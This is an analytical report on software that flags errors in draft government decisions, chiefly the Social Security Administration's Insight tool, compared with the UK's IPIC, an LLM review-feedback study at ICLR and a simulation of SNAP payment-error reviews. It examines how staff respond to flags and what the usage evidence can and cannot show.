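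Designers also have to decide what to display when the program finds nothing. Ray and Sklar estimate that Insight correctly identified more than a third of the issues that lead the Appeals Council to remand cases, so it may miss up to two-thirds of them. Adjudicators could take an empty report to mean that the decision has no errors, so it would be safer to list the checks that the program ran and the kinds of error it cannot detect.

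Insight also supplies information unrelated to errors. It calculates the deadline for requesting review, allowing for weekends and federal holidays, and alerts the user if the request seems to have arrived late. It calculates the claimant's body mass index from self-reported height and weight. An analyst can also generate an analysis document with one click, with the case details filled in. These features give people a reason to open the program even if they doubt the flags. They also carry a small risk, because a wrong value that the software copies into an analysis looks as if the analyst checked it.

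### Voluntary and compulsory use

SSA let its appeals staff choose whether to use Insight. After a pilot in early 2017, it made the tool available to all analysts and adjudicators in the appeals office that August. As of February 2019, SSA had no plans to require them to use Insight, although its own studies had been favorable. The Inspector General recommended that SSA decide whether to make the tool mandatory for analysts, and SSA agreed.

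The rule was stricter in hearing offices, where SSA required all decision writers to run Insight on fully favorable decisions, which grant everything the claimant asked for. SSA began introducing the tool at five sites in September 2017 and finished the national rollout to decision writers a year later.

If use is voluntary, the flags reach people already inclined to double-check their work and may never reach those who make the most mistakes. Compulsory use means every writer has to run the program, but a writer can meet that requirement by clicking the button and closing the report. SSA had also introduced numerical productivity standards for decision writers in 2016 and 2017, so a writer who stopped to investigate a flag had less time to meet them.

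The requirement to run Insight applied only to fully favorable decisions, not to denials. Ms. Reyes's draft is a denial, so nobody would have had to run Insight on it, even though the flag about her age would have changed the result.

SSA said it brought Insight to the hearing offices to reduce remands. A rule limited to fully favorable decisions could do little to reduce them, because most cases that claimants take to the Appeals Council are denials. There is still a reasonable argument for checking awards, since appeals and SSA's small random reviews rarely catch a mistaken one.

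Running the tool more often on awards than on denials could also tilt results against claimants. If a flag leads a judge to reconsider an award, the claimant may lose some or all of it but cannot gain, whereas reconsidering a denial can only help the claimant or leave the result unchanged. Suppose an office drafts 1,000 awards and 1,000 denials, and each group includes 20 wrong outcomes that the tool's flags would reveal. If writers run the tool on every award but on only 30 percent of denials, the office would correct all 20 mistaken awards and about 6 of the mistaken denials. The software treats both groups alike in this invented example, so the imbalance comes entirely from the rule about when to use it.

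The real effect may have been much smaller, because many flags probably led to better-written reasons for the same outcome. In early 2019, SSA was still planning to record how often users changed a decision after seeing a flag, so the audit could not measure whether flags shifted decisions in one direction.

SSA may have started with fully favorable decisions because it had just rewritten its template for them. The new template was meant to focus writers on the main points of the analysis, and SSA's deployment plan included building it into Insight. SSA also planned to cover denials, which shows that it meant the difference to be temporary. In April 2019, it told the Inspector General that it would build Insight into all compatible decision templates in fiscal year 2020.

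Glaze and colleagues wrote in 2022 that SSA's Insight tool had been fully deployed at the hearing level since late 2018. Hearing staff therefore had access to it, but this does not establish that writers had to run it on denials, so the 2019 plan is not proof that the rule changed.

### The cost of accepting and dismissing

Accepting advice and dismissing it rarely take the same effort. The best known dispute about this concerns Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which the UK Home Office uses in immigration enforcement. IPIC recommends actions and does not check drafted decisions for errors. The Home Office, quoted by the UK's information regulator, the ICO, says IPIC applies "business rules" that include or exclude records under certain conditions and recommend the next immigration action staff could consider. Its stated purpose is to save officials from searching for the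 next suitable case. Computer Weekly says more starkly that the tool recommends whether migrants should be deported.

Privacy International, a campaign group that has studied Home Office disclosures about IPIC, argues that accepting a recommendation takes officials much less work than rejecting one. It also says that officials have longer to change a rejection than to change an acceptance. It asks what would stop officials who face demanding targets and a backlog of cases from approving recommendations without scrutiny. It quotes a supporter of its campaign who says that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons.

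These statements are consistent with reports that IPIC requires written reasons only for a rejection, but they don't prove it. Officials might leave out reasons for accepting because the system doesn't require them, or because they neglect a general duty to record them. Privacy International is also a party to the dispute, having filed a complaint with the ICO about IPIC and a second tool in August 2025. Its claims about the design are allegations in that complaint, not findings by the regulator.

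If the reports are right, the rule would give officials a reason to accept recommendations they disagree with. For example, if accepting takes one click and each rejection needs five minutes of writing, an official who receives 40 recommendations a day and disagrees with 8 would spend 40 minutes a day writing rejections. The official could save that time by accepting everything. The shorter period for changing an acceptance would make matters worse, because hasty acceptances would be harder to undo than rejections.

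With error-flagging tools, agreeing usually takes more work than disagreeing. A writer who agrees with an Insight flag has to rework the draft and perhaps consult the judge, while a writer who disagrees can leave the text alone. Insight's design may therefore encourage people to ignore good flags, whereas IPIC's reported design would encourage them to follow bad recommendations. An agency should not assume that a danger reported for one kind of tool is the main danger with another.

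One remedy is to ask writers for a short reason whether they accept or dismiss a flag. They might choose from a list when dismissing one ("the draft covers this in other words", "the policy has an exception") and note what changed when accepting one. This makes the two responses closer in effort, but people soon learn to pick the first item on a list. Asking for reasons only on flags that could affect the outcome would limit the extra work and might produce more honest answers.

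Reporting a wrong flag to the developers takes further effort. Insight has a built-in way to do this, and 97 of the 274 users in the Inspector General's survey said they had reported problems. SSA nevertheless described the rate of feedback as fairly minimal. Most people who see a wrong flag have little to gain from reporting it, because the fix mainly benefits later users.

### How many flags appear

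A tool that runs many checks can produce enough false flags to be a nuisance, even if each check is usually right. Suppose a tool runs 30 checks on every draft, about as many as Insight does, and each check wrongly flags 2 percent of sound drafts. A sound draft would receive 0.6 false flags on average (30 × 0.02), and a judge who reads 500 sound drafts a year would see about 300. If the checks are independent, 45 percent of sound drafts would receive at least one false flag (1 − 0.98³⁰).

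People who see many unhelpful warnings tend to pay less attention to all of them, including the important ones. This is called *alert fatigue*, and it is a familiar problem in hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and doses. Doctors override many of these warnings and prescribe the drug anyway. The medical experience is a useful caution for agencies, although it comes from another field. A high override rate does not by itself prove that users are careless. For example, a doctor is right to dismiss a warning about an interaction that the patient has tolerated for years. To learn whether overrides are a problem, someone has to review individual cases and decide which warnings deserved a response.

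Alerts also differ in whether they interrupt the user. A pop-up that blocks the screen is hard to miss, but it breaks concentration, and the quickest way to continue is to close it. Insight runs when a member of staff clicks on it and lists its results in a report, which is less disruptive and lets users finish their own analysis first. Fifteen respondents to the Inspector General's survey said they used the tool mainly to double-check their work in this way. But a report is easy to skim or leave unopened.

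Many unwelcome flags are accurate. In the same survey, 49 comments said that Insight's flags were not material. Of these, 41 came from the appeals office, or about one in five of the tool's users there, compared with one in nine in the hearing offices. The standard of review may explain some of the difference. A decision writer has good reason to fix a gap in the reasoning even if the outcome is sound, but an appeals analyst may conclude that the same gap gives the Council no basis for disturbing the decision. The same set of flags may therefore be about right for the hearing offices but too large for the appeals office.

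Designers can reduce the number of flags by ranking them according to their likely effect on the outcome, or by combining those that share a cause, such as one misread impairment. They can also switch off the checks that users dismiss most often, but relying on dismissals alone is risky because users may be dismissing correct flags that are tedious to act on.

### Feedback on past decisions

SSA also gives judges and managers summaries of errors in decisions that are already final, a practice that began years before Insight. Ray and Sklar write that hearing-office managers used to give each judge a monthly count of cases decided, but no information about the quality of those decisions. SSA measured quality with a national sample too small to include even one case from every adjudicator each year.

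Ray and Sklar give an example of the effects of one-sided feedback. SSA allowed senior attorneys in hearing offices to approve strong claims without a hearing. According to Ray and Sklar, the feedback these attorneys received rewarded paying claims over caution, while checks on their work weakened. The number of claims they approved grew from several thousand a year to 54,186 in 2010. When the Appeals Council later reviewed some of these decisions, it found a significant number of errors.

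Staff in the Office of Appellate Operations compared hearing offices by turning the remand reasons stored in the Appeals Council's electronic form into *heat maps*, tables in which darker shading marks more frequent errors. Glaze and colleagues print a sample that compares federal district courts instead. Each row is a reason for remand, each column is a court, and each cell shows the percentage of that court's remands that cited the reason. SSA executives presented such data at conferences of federal judges, most of whom had never seen detailed figures about their own decisions.

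A heat map helps an agency choose training topics or find a policy that many people misunderstand, but it is easy to misread because the percentages are shares of remands, not of all decisions. Suppose one office has 10 remands, 5 of them for ignoring a medical opinion, and another office of the same size has 100 remands, 30 of them for that reason. The first office gets the darker cell (50 percent against 30), although the second had six times as many remands for that error. On a map of courts, a dark cell may also reflect what the judges of that court look for.

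SSA also gave individual judges feedback through "focused reviews", which began in 2011. Experienced analysts examined a set of decisions by one judge, or decisions on one issue. SSA mainly chose judges who were unusual on some measure, typically two or more standard deviations from the average. The analysts reported to headquarters, which arranged for managing judges to discuss the results with the judge concerned. Ray and Sklar say the reviews were controversial at first and some judges accepted them only grudgingly. The reviews gave a judge specific information about how he or she had handled evidence and policy, but they took so much time that SSA could review only a few judges or issues each year.

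To reach everyone else, SSA built a web portal called "How MI Doing" (MI stands for management information). Judges could see figures on their own output and quality, updated daily, beside averages for their office, their region and the country. The main quality figure was the *agreement rate*, the percentage of a judge's reviewed decisions that the Appeals Council did not remand or reverse for reasons within the judge's control. For example, a remand caused by evidence that arrived after the decision did not count against the judge.

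The portal linked these figures to training, giving judges guidance to act on that a percentage alone does not provide. A judge whose decisions were sent back because of a particular issue could open a module on it. The module began with a desk guide to common mistakes and how to avoid them, and further levels contained training materials and the underlying law.

Ray and Sklar report that the national agreement rate rose from the mid-70s in 2012 to nearly 90 percent by 2015, and they credit the new information with improving decisions. But there was no comparison group, and SSA was changing other things in the same period, including its procedural guidance. It had also limited the number of cases a judge could take in a year, because quality fell when judges worked extremely fast. The feedback may well have helped, but we cannot separate its effect from the effects of these other changes.

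The agreement rate is also an unreliable measure of any one judge's work, as Ray and Sklar partly acknowledge, because the Council reviews only a small share of each judge's decisions. Suppose it reviews 20 of a judge's decisions and leaves 16 undisturbed, for an agreement rate of 80 percent. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way, so the judge could be well above or well below the national average. Because the rate changes daily, judges may read meaning into random variation. They may also be tempted to grant doubtful claims, because the Council rarely reviews grants. Comparisons between judges also raise questions of judicial independence, which limit what managers can do with the numbers.

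Even accurate feedback of this kind comes too late for the claimants in the cases it is based on, and it may come late for others. A judge who decides 500 cases a year and learns of a recurring mistake six months after first making it has already decided about 250 more cases.

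## What happens to a flag

A flag on a draft decision can still help the claimant in that case if someone checks it and corrects the error behind it. But clearing a flag is easier than correcting the error, because a writer can often clear it by changing a few words that may leave the error in place.

### Checking and dismissing

A person who opens a flag has to check whether the program read the draft correctly and whether the policy behind the flag applies to the case. In Ms. Reyes's draft denial, the writer can confirm in under a minute that the residual functional capacity contains no mental limitation. Finding out whether policy requires one takes longer and may mean asking the judge.

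The flag about standing and walking fails at the first check, so the writer should dismiss it and leave the passage alone.

People also dismiss flags that are correct. A writer may confirm that a citation is incomplete but decide that it doesn't matter. If the software records only the dismissal, the agency can't tell this case from a false flag. An agency that counts every dismissal as a false flag will underestimate the tool's precision.

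The writer may also be unable to tell from the available documents whether a flag is right. The flag then has to go to someone who can find out more, but a writer with a deadline may be tempted to dismiss it.

After correcting an error, the writer or judge needs to reread the rest of the decision, because one changed finding can contradict another. Running the tool again helps, but a clean second report only means that the text passes the tool's checks. SSA's early usage figures for Insight do not show how often staff reran the tool after making corrections because, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, SSA counted each run as a separate use, including repeat runs by one employee on the same decision.

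### Four kinds of remediation

The simplest fix is to correct a slip, where the text fails to record what the judge decided or what the file shows. A mistyped date or a wrong page number is usually a slip, but not every error that can be corrected with a small edit is one. The draft in Ms. Reyes's case cites a clinic note as showing that she can lift 20 pounds, when the note gives 10. Changing the number is enough if the judge relied on the correct figure and the writer mistyped it. But if the judge believed she could lift 20 pounds, the residual functional capacity rests on a false fact, and changing the number doesn't fix that. The writer therefore has to check whether anything else in the decision relied on the wrong figure.

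A second way to remedy a flagged error is to rewrite the reasons while keeping the finding. Suppose the judge read the psychiatrist's opinion, rejected it because it conflicted with later treatment notes, and forgot to tell the writer. The decision is then incomplete, and adding the judge's explanation makes it more accurate. The explanation has to come from the judge, because a writer who adds a plausible reason without asking is guessing what the judge thought.

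The federal regulation on hearing decisions, reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller as *The decision of an administrative law judge*, requires a written decision with findings of fact and reasons. The judge must also base the decision on the preponderance of the evidence, meaning what is more likely than not. A well-written explanation satisfies the first requirement but does not guarantee that the evidence supports the decision.

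Sometimes the judge has to reopen a finding and decide the point again. The age rule in Ms. Reyes's draft is an easy example. The depression is harder, because the judge should go back to the medical evidence before either adding a mental limitation or finding that the depression was not severe. Either choice affects later steps, because the residual functional capacity determines which jobs she can do. The judge may also keep the original finding, and the flag was still useful if the judge really did reconsider it.

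The slowest way to resolve a flag is to gather more evidence. If the psychiatrist wrote that Ms. Reyes has "poor concentration" without saying how long she can stay on a task, rereading won't settle what limitation to include. The judge might write to the psychiatrist or question the vocational expert further, and Ms. Reyes waits in the meantime, possibly without income.

One flag can call for any of these four responses, and a program that reads only the draft can't determine which one is needed. The responses range from a few seconds' work to several weeks' delay, so busy staff have a reason to choose the quickest one that clears the flag. General statements about remediation are therefore hard to interpret. Glaze and colleagues write that Insight was associated with better rates of remediation during drafting in SSA's internal studies. The evidence comes from real cases, but "remediation"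 could mean a corrected citation or a reconsidered finding.

### When better reasons protect a wrong outcome

The most worrying response to a correct flag is to repair the reasons without checking the outcome. Suppose Ms. Reyes's depression prevents her from working regular hours. After seeing the flag, the writer adds a limit to simple, routine tasks, and the judge approves it without reopening the medical file. The decision no longer contradicts itself, but it still wrongly denies her claim.

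The claimant is also less likely to win on appeal, because the Appeals Council does not reweigh the evidence. The contradiction might have led the Council to remand the case for another hearing, where she might have been awarded benefits.

The Social Security Administration's *Top 10 Remand Reasons Cited by the Court on Remands to SSA* lists the reasons federal courts gave for sending cases back. In fiscal year 2010, the most common was that the administrative law judge had rejected the opinion of a treating doctor or other treating source "without adequate articulation". This made up 15.7 percent of all the reasons cited. Failure to discuss the proper factors when assessing the claimant's credibility made up 8.7 percent, and failure to identify or discuss a treating source's opinion made up 6.7 percent. These figures are old and cover only the courts. All three reasons concern something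 missing from the written explanation, so a writer could often remove the ground for remand by adding text.

An invented example shows how this could mislead an agency. Suppose claimants appeal 100 poorly explained denials, 20 of which have the wrong outcome. The Council remands 60 percent of them whether or not the outcome is right, because it can't tell from the decision. It therefore sends back 12 of the 20 wrong denials, and a second hearing corrects them all. Now suppose a tool prompts writers to improve the reasons in all 100 decisions but no outcome changes, and the Council remands only 10 percent. Remands fall from 60 to 10, but only 2 of the 20 wrong denials come back. The agency appears to have improved greatly, but 10 more claimants go without benefits they should have received.

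The other 80 claimants were correctly denied, but under the old reasons 48 of them would have gone through a second hearing and lost again. Better reasons spare them the wait, give them an explanation they can understand, and free hearing time for other people. An agency therefore has good grounds for wanting its writers to fix poor explanations.

Writing reasons can also expose a wrong outcome. A judge who tries to explain why the psychiatrist was mistaken may find no good explanation and change the decision. This depends on the judge returning to the evidence before settling on the text. It is much less likely if the judge receives a finished paragraph and only has to approve it.

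### How conference reviewers revised their judgements

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), a large randomised study, measured how often reviewers revised their written assessments of research papers after automated feedback. It covered real reviews for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI research conference. Each review has written comments and numerical scores, and the conference uses the reviews in deciding which submitted papers to accept. Like judges, reviewers have to support a conclusion with reasons, although they do not apply law or decide anyone's benefits.

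The tool commented on vague criticism, unprofessional remarks, and questions that the paper already answered. Two copies of a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, each read the paper and the review and drafted comments. The model then merged the two lists, removed inaccurate or trivial comments, and put the rest in a standard format. The system posted the feedback only if it passed automated tests. The process took about a minute and cost around 50 cents per review.

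Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly assigned papers to three groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews would receive feedback. The feedback appeared about an hour after a reviewer submitted a review. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see it, and the reviewer was free to ignore it. Authors saw only each review as it stood when the review period ended.

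Reviewers updated 26.6 percent of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback and 9.4 percent of the 22,364 reviews in the control group. Both figures exclude very small edits, such as typing corrections.

This comparison slightly exaggerates the tool's effect. The researchers selected 22,467 reviews for feedback, but about 3,500 received none, mostly because the software found nothing to comment on. The 26.6 percent excludes those reviews, while the control group includes similar ones. If none of the excluded reviews were updated, the update rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4 percent. The gap would be 13 percentage points rather than 17, which is still substantial.

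Nearly three-quarters of the reviewers who received feedback made no real change to their reviews. Those who did revise typically acted on about two out of every three comments. Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers incorporated 17.7 percent of all 69,836 comments, using the same language model to judge whether each comment had influenced the revised text. Reviewers who revised acted on a larger share of the comments when they had received fewer. Long lists may discourage people, but the pattern could also reflect differences between the reviews, since the researchers did not randomise the number of comments.

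Reviewers mostly revised their reasons and kept their conclusions. Selection for feedback added about 14 words to the average review, and reviewers who updated after feedback added about 80. During the review period, 8.1 percent of reviewers who received feedback changed at least one score, compared with 7.5 percent of controls, and the average change in scores did not differ significantly. The conference accepted 32.3 percent of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8 percent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Zou and Thakkar write in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* that this is consistent with the tool's purpose, which was to improve discussion between authors and reviewers, not to argue for or against a paper.

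The software supplied some of the new reasons. One reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method on too narrow a set of visual tasks. The tool suggested an example question for the authors, and the reviewer pasted it into the review word for word. The review became more specific, but the added text reveals little about what the reviewer thought. In another case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The tool flagged that the paper already gave results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 and a particular dataset instead. That may have been the reviewer's original question, or a way to keep the criticism after losing its original basis. A judge could respond to a flag in either way.

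Two AI researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. The sample included only reviews where the reviewer had acted on more than 60 percent of the feedback, so the result doesn't show the average effect of receiving it. A clearer review can still be wrong, and Thakkar and colleagues did not measure whether the revised reviews judged the papers more accurately, or how often reviewers followed mistaken feedback. The tool also rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because they had instructed it to do so only when it was certain and could quote the paper. The study is therefore good evidence that feedback leads some people to rewrite their reasons, but weak evidence about whether it leads them to correct wrong conclusions.

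### How responses determine the number of errors

A simple calculation shows how much depends on people's responses. It needs four facts about the decisions and the tool:

- *N* is the number of decisions, and *p* is the share of them that contain an error.
- *r* is the tool's recall, and *π* is its precision.

It also needs four facts about the people:

- *a* is the share of correct flags that lead to a real correction.
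- *b* is the share of false flags that people wrongly follow, each time creating a new error.
- *u* is the share of errors that people would catch without the tool.
- *v* is the share of unflagged errors that they catch when they have the tool.

There are *Np* errors in the drafts, and the tool correctly flags *Npr* of them. If these make up a share *π* of all flags, the number of false flags is:

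*F* = *Npr*(1 − *π*)/*π*

Without the tool, *Np*(1 − *u*) errors remain after people have checked the drafts. With the tool, the remaining errors are the flagged ones that nobody corrected, the unflagged ones that nobody caught, and the new ones that people created by following false flags. Subtracting these from the first figure gives the fall in errors:

*Npr*(*a* − *u*) − *Np*(1 − *r*)(*u* − *v*) − *Fb*

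The first term is the benefit of flags on real errors. The second is the loss if having a tool makes people check the rest of the draft less carefully. The third is the harm from following false flags.

As an invented example, suppose an office drafts 1,000 decisions, 20 percent of which contain an error. The tool has 80 percent recall and 80 percent precision, so it flags 160 errors, misses 40 and raises 40 false flags. Staff correct 80 percent of the correctly flagged errors and follow 10 percent of the false flags. They would have caught 30 percent of errors without the tool, but they catch only 20 percent of the errors it misses.

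| Errors that remain | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| The 160 errors that the tool flags | 112 | 32 |
| The 40 errors that it misses | 28 | 32 |
| New errors from false flags | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 140 | 68 |

The office's decisions contain 72 fewer errors. At this level of precision, false flags do little harm. Even if staff followed all 40 false flags, the tool would still reduce errors by 36.

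If precision drops to 40 percent and nothing else changes, the same 160 correct flags come with 240 false ones. Staff who follow 10 percent of these create 24 new errors, and the improvement shrinks to 52. The tool stops helping if they follow about 32 percent. In general, the break-even value of *b* is:

*b* = *π*/(1 − *π*) × [(*a* − *u*) − (1 − *r*)(*u* − *v*)/*r*]

This expression does not include the number of decisions or the error rate. The error rate still matters, because a tool usually has lower precision when errors are rare.

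The calculation also shows how much the improvement shrinks when staff repair only the wording. An agency might report that staff acted on 80 percent of correct flags, although in half of those cases they changed the text and left the error in place. The true value of *a* would then be 0.4, and the improvement in the original example would fall from 72 errors to 8. An agency that counted only closed flags would miss nearly all of this difference.

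A tool with good precision can still make decisions worse overall if its recall is low and people assume that unflagged decisions are correct. If the tool in the original example flagged only a third of errors, it would reduce the total by about 18. But if staff also stopped looking for errors that it had not flagged, so that *v* fell to zero, the office would issue about 8 more errors than it did without the tool. How far people defer to such tools, and under what conditions, is a separate empirical question.

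The formula allows at most one error per decision, whereas Ms. Reyes's draft has four. It treats all errors as equally harmful, so a wrong page number counts as much as a wrongful denial. It also uses the same value of *u* for flagged and unflagged errors, so it overstates the benefit if the tool mostly finds mistakes a careful reader would have noticed anyway.

The values can also affect one another. Staff who see 240 false flags may stop taking the correct ones seriously. If *a* fell from 0.8 to 0.5 when precision dropped to 40 percent, the tool would prevent a net total of only 4 errors, even if staff still followed just 10 percent of false flags.

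### A simulation of food-assistance reviews

The formula leaves out staff time, but an agency has to consider whether its reviewers would do more good by checking flags or by looking for errors themselves. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compared these options in a simulation. Under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), state agencies in the United States decide which low-income households are eligible for help buying food and how much each receives.

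A 2025 federal law gives states a strong reason to reduce errors. From October 2027, a state must pay part of its SNAP benefit costs if its payment error rate is 6 percent or higher. The rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits. The state's share starts at 5 percent of benefits, which could cost some states hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more.

One response is to have an experienced reviewer check a case after the caseworker has made a preliminary decision and before the state pays anything. States can't review every case in full, so Chohlas-Wood compared three ways to direct reviewers' work. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and reviewers search chosen parts of the riskiest ones, such as earned income. In the second, an AI tool flags specific discrepancies, for example between a pay stub and the wages the caseworker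 entered. In the third, which combines the two, reviewers check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

The data came from federal quality reviews of real SNAP cases, in which auditors had recorded each payment error and its cause. The risk model learned from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and the simulation used cases from 2024. But no AI tool read any case file. Chohlas-Wood created simulated flags by taking the recorded errors, leaving some out at random and adding false ones. The main assumptions were:

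- An AI tool can detect errors visible in the information already in the file, such as arithmetic mistakes, but not income that the household never reported.
- It flags 80 percent of detectable errors, and 80 percent of its flags are correct.
- A reviewer takes 5 minutes to check a flag and corrects 80 percent of the real errors behind the flags.
- An ordinary search of one part of a case takes 10 minutes. If that part contains errors, the reviewer has a 50 percent chance of correcting them all.

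Of the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia, 27 started at or above the 6 percent threshold. Combined review brought 26 of them below it, risk-based review 25, and AI flags alone 19. In the 25 places where both combined and risk-based review succeeded, risk-based review cost about seven times as much at the median. Review nearly always cost far less than the smallest penalty the state would otherwise face.

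In California, AI flags alone quickly brought the error rate below 6 percent, while risk-based review needed about ten times as much staff time to do the same. In Massachusetts, reviewers ran out of flags before the error rate fell that low, because too many of the errors left no trace in the file. They had to find the remaining errors through ordinary searches.

Much of the sevenfold difference follows from the assumptions about reviewers. At 5 minutes per flag, a reviewer checks 12 flags an hour. About 9.6 are correct, and the reviewer corrects 80 percent of those errors, or 7.7 an hour. A reviewer who searches for errors can check 6 parts of cases an hour. With a 50 percent success rate, that reviewer would correct only 3 errors an hour even if every part contained one. Many parts will contain no error, so the actual gap is wider.

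Chohlas-Wood tested how the result changed under other assumptions, varying one at a time:

| Assumption | Median cost of risk-based review relative to combined review |
|---|---|
| Main assumptions | About 7 times |
| Checking a flag takes 2.5 minutes | 8.0 times |
| Checking a flag takes 10 minutes | 4.2 times |
| An ordinary search takes 5 minutes | 3.5 times |
| An ordinary search takes 20 minutes | 14.0 times |
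| An ordinary search succeeds 80 percent of the time | 2.8 times |
| An ordinary search succeeds 90 percent of the time | 2.5 times |
| Risk scores reveal exactly which cases contain errors | 3.0 times |

The combined method kept its advantage in most places under every test, so the direction of the result is fairly robust within the model. The size of the advantage is much less certain. Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced caseworkers checked both earned and unearned income in under 5 minutes per case. In the simulation, the same two searches take 20 minutes under the main assumptions and 10 minutes in the fastest test. Quick checks may miss more errors, but if real reviewers are that fast, risk-based review would look considerably better than it does in the simulation.

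The tests leave out two of the most important responses to flags. The simulated reviewers never follow a false flag, so *b* is zero and a false flag only wastes 5 minutes. In reality, a reviewer who accepts a false flag about a household's wages may wrongly cut its benefits. Chohlas-Wood notes that false flags could also delay approval or lead to burdensome requests for documents, harms that the simulation does not include.

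The precision of the flags also stays at 80 percent throughout. If it fell to 40 percent, reviewers would need about twice as much time to find the same number of real errors. For checking flags, this would resemble the test in which each check took 10 minutes and the cost ratio fell to 4.2. The effect on the combined method could be worse, because reviewers do not search flagged cases for other errors, so more false flags would exclude more cases from an ordinary search.

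This rule amounts to setting *v* at zero for every flagged case, and it already affects the main results. The District of Columbia had to eliminate about 57 percent of its error dollars, but the combined method eliminated only 55 percent. In another version, where reviewers also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases, the District reached the target, but most other places had to spend more to reach it.

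The simulation shows which assumptions affect the cost most, which can help a state decide what to measure, but it can't establish how reviewers would behave. Chohlas-Wood also tried correction rates of 60 and 100 percent for flagged errors. At 60 percent, the combined method brought 24 of the 27 places below the threshold, and at 100 percent it brought all of them. Nobody observed reviewers to learn which rate is realistic. In the model, reviewers check every flag with equal care, but a real reviewer who has found most flags to be correct may start confirming them without opening the pay stub. Chohlas-Wood recommends comparing a tool's flags with independent human assessments, then running pilots to measure how quickly and accurately reviewers resolve flags in their normal work.

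## What has been measured in working agencies

In January 2017, SSA gave Insight to some of the analysts in its appeals office and began to study how its staff used the tool. The figures from that pilot and the two years after it are the most detailed published evidence about an error-flagging tool in an adjudicating agency, but they are old and describe an early version of the software.

### Insight in the appeals office

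The pilot took place in three branches that handled disability appeals and one that did quality reviews. Analysts could choose whether to take part. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, 46 analysts (83 percent of those with access) used Insight on 660 hearing decisions, or about 14 per analyst. Nearly all participants said they understood the flags, most called them accurate and useful, and more than 70 percent said they would use the tool again.

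Before the release, there was concern that Insight would slow people down. Glaze and colleagues write that SSA found no harm to case-processing efficiency, and that this result helped persuade the office to offer the tool to everyone. A trial of this size can show that people can use a program and don't mind it, but it is too small to show much about its effect on decisions.

The office then looked at about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all its analysts had access. Analysts used Insight 55 to 60 percent of the time. The adjudicators who act on the analysts' recommendations used it about 25 percent of the time. The cases of users and non-users differed in three ways:

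| Measure | Insight users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases that an adjudicator returned to the analyst for quality problems | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Average processing time | 4.7 days shorter | |

Adjudicators sent back 126 of every 1,000 cases from Insight users and 215 of every 1,000 from non-users. If Insight caused that difference, it greatly reduced the office's rework.

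A separate study found that two of Insight's flags had precision above 86 percent, meaning fewer than one in seven alerts was false. Use of the tool was again associated with better work on the issues those flags cover. But Insight has about 30 checks, and some are much harder to automate than others, so the results for two flags are weak evidence about the rest.

### Did Insight cause the difference?

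Analysts decided when to run Insight, and those who ran it most may already have been the most careful. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose two groups of analysts each handle 1,000 cases. Careful analysts use the tool on 85 percent of their cases, and adjudicators return 8 percent of their work. Hurried analysts use it on 30 percent, and adjudicators return 25 percent. Suppose also that the tool has no effect, so each group's return rate is the same with or without it.

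| Analysts | Cases with the tool | Returned | Cases without the tool | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 850 | 68 | 150 | 12 |
| Hurried | 300 | 75 | 700 | 175 |
| Total | 1,150 | 143 (12.4%) | 850 | 187 (22.0%) |

These totals are very close to SSA's real figures, even though the tool in the example has no effect. The example assumes that hurried analysts have three times as much work returned as careful ones. The real gap may have been smaller, but SSA's published figures can't rule this explanation out.

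Analysts who used Insight and those who did not may also have had different kinds of cases. Insight could not yet check dismissals or partially favorable decisions. If the office counted these among the non-users' cases, it was partly comparing different kinds of decisions. The Inspector General's report does not specify how the office handled them.

The higher error count is also ambiguous. In 100 cases, users recorded 90 errors and non-users recorded 70. The extra 20 may be real errors that non-users overlooked, as SSA interpreted them, but analysts who copied flags without checking them would also record more errors. If 86 percent of the copied flags were correct, about 17 of the extra 20 errors would be real and 3 would be false. Careful checking and unchecked copying would produce similar totals, so the only way to tell them apart is to reread the cases.

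The return rate is better evidence because it reflects an adjudicator's opinion of the analyst's work, but adjudicators sometimes used Insight too. An adjudicator who saw a flag that the analyst had never seen had a reason to return the case. If both had seen the same flags, the adjudicator was less likely to find anything unexpected, even if both had accepted a flag that was wrong. Both effects would make analysts who used Insight look better than those who didn't.

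Most of the 4.7 days saved per case must be time that cases spent waiting, rather than time staff spent working on them. Glaze and colleagues report that the office completed 161 cases per staff member in fiscal year 2017, or roughly one every day and a half, so nobody could save 4.7 working days on each. Fewer returns would explain some of the difference. If each return added 15 days to a case, a gap of 8.9 percentage points in the return rate would account for about 1.3 days on average.

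Before comparing processing times, the office also removed the delays from referrals to medical staff, critical cases and actions that need two appeals judges. SSA requires two judges to sign a remand or a new decision by the Appeals Council. If a flag leads an analyst to recommend a remand, the case will usually take longer, and the adjusted figure appears to leave out that delay. The adjustment makes sense for judging how fast analysts work, but it may understate how long claimants wait when the tool finds a possible error.

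The evidence modestly supports the view that Insight improved analysts' work, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much. Looking harder for errors would normally take analysts longer, yet users recorded more errors and their cases moved faster. The gap in returns is large, so Insight could be worthwhile even if it explained only part of it.

It also covers only the first five months. The office stopped tracking Insight's performance after that because staff had to update the reports by hand. People may use a new tool more attentively than a familiar one, or they may get better at it with practice, so the early results could overstate or understate later ones.

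### What users thought of it

The Inspector General sent a survey to 633 employees with access to Insight in 2018, and 302 replied. Of these, 274 had used the tool at least once.

| Answer | Appeals office (204 users) | Hearing offices (70 users) | Total (274) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used it in all or most cases | 162 | 31 | 193 |
| Understood the flags | 201 | 68 | 269 |
| Found the flags accurate | 163 | 56 | 219 |
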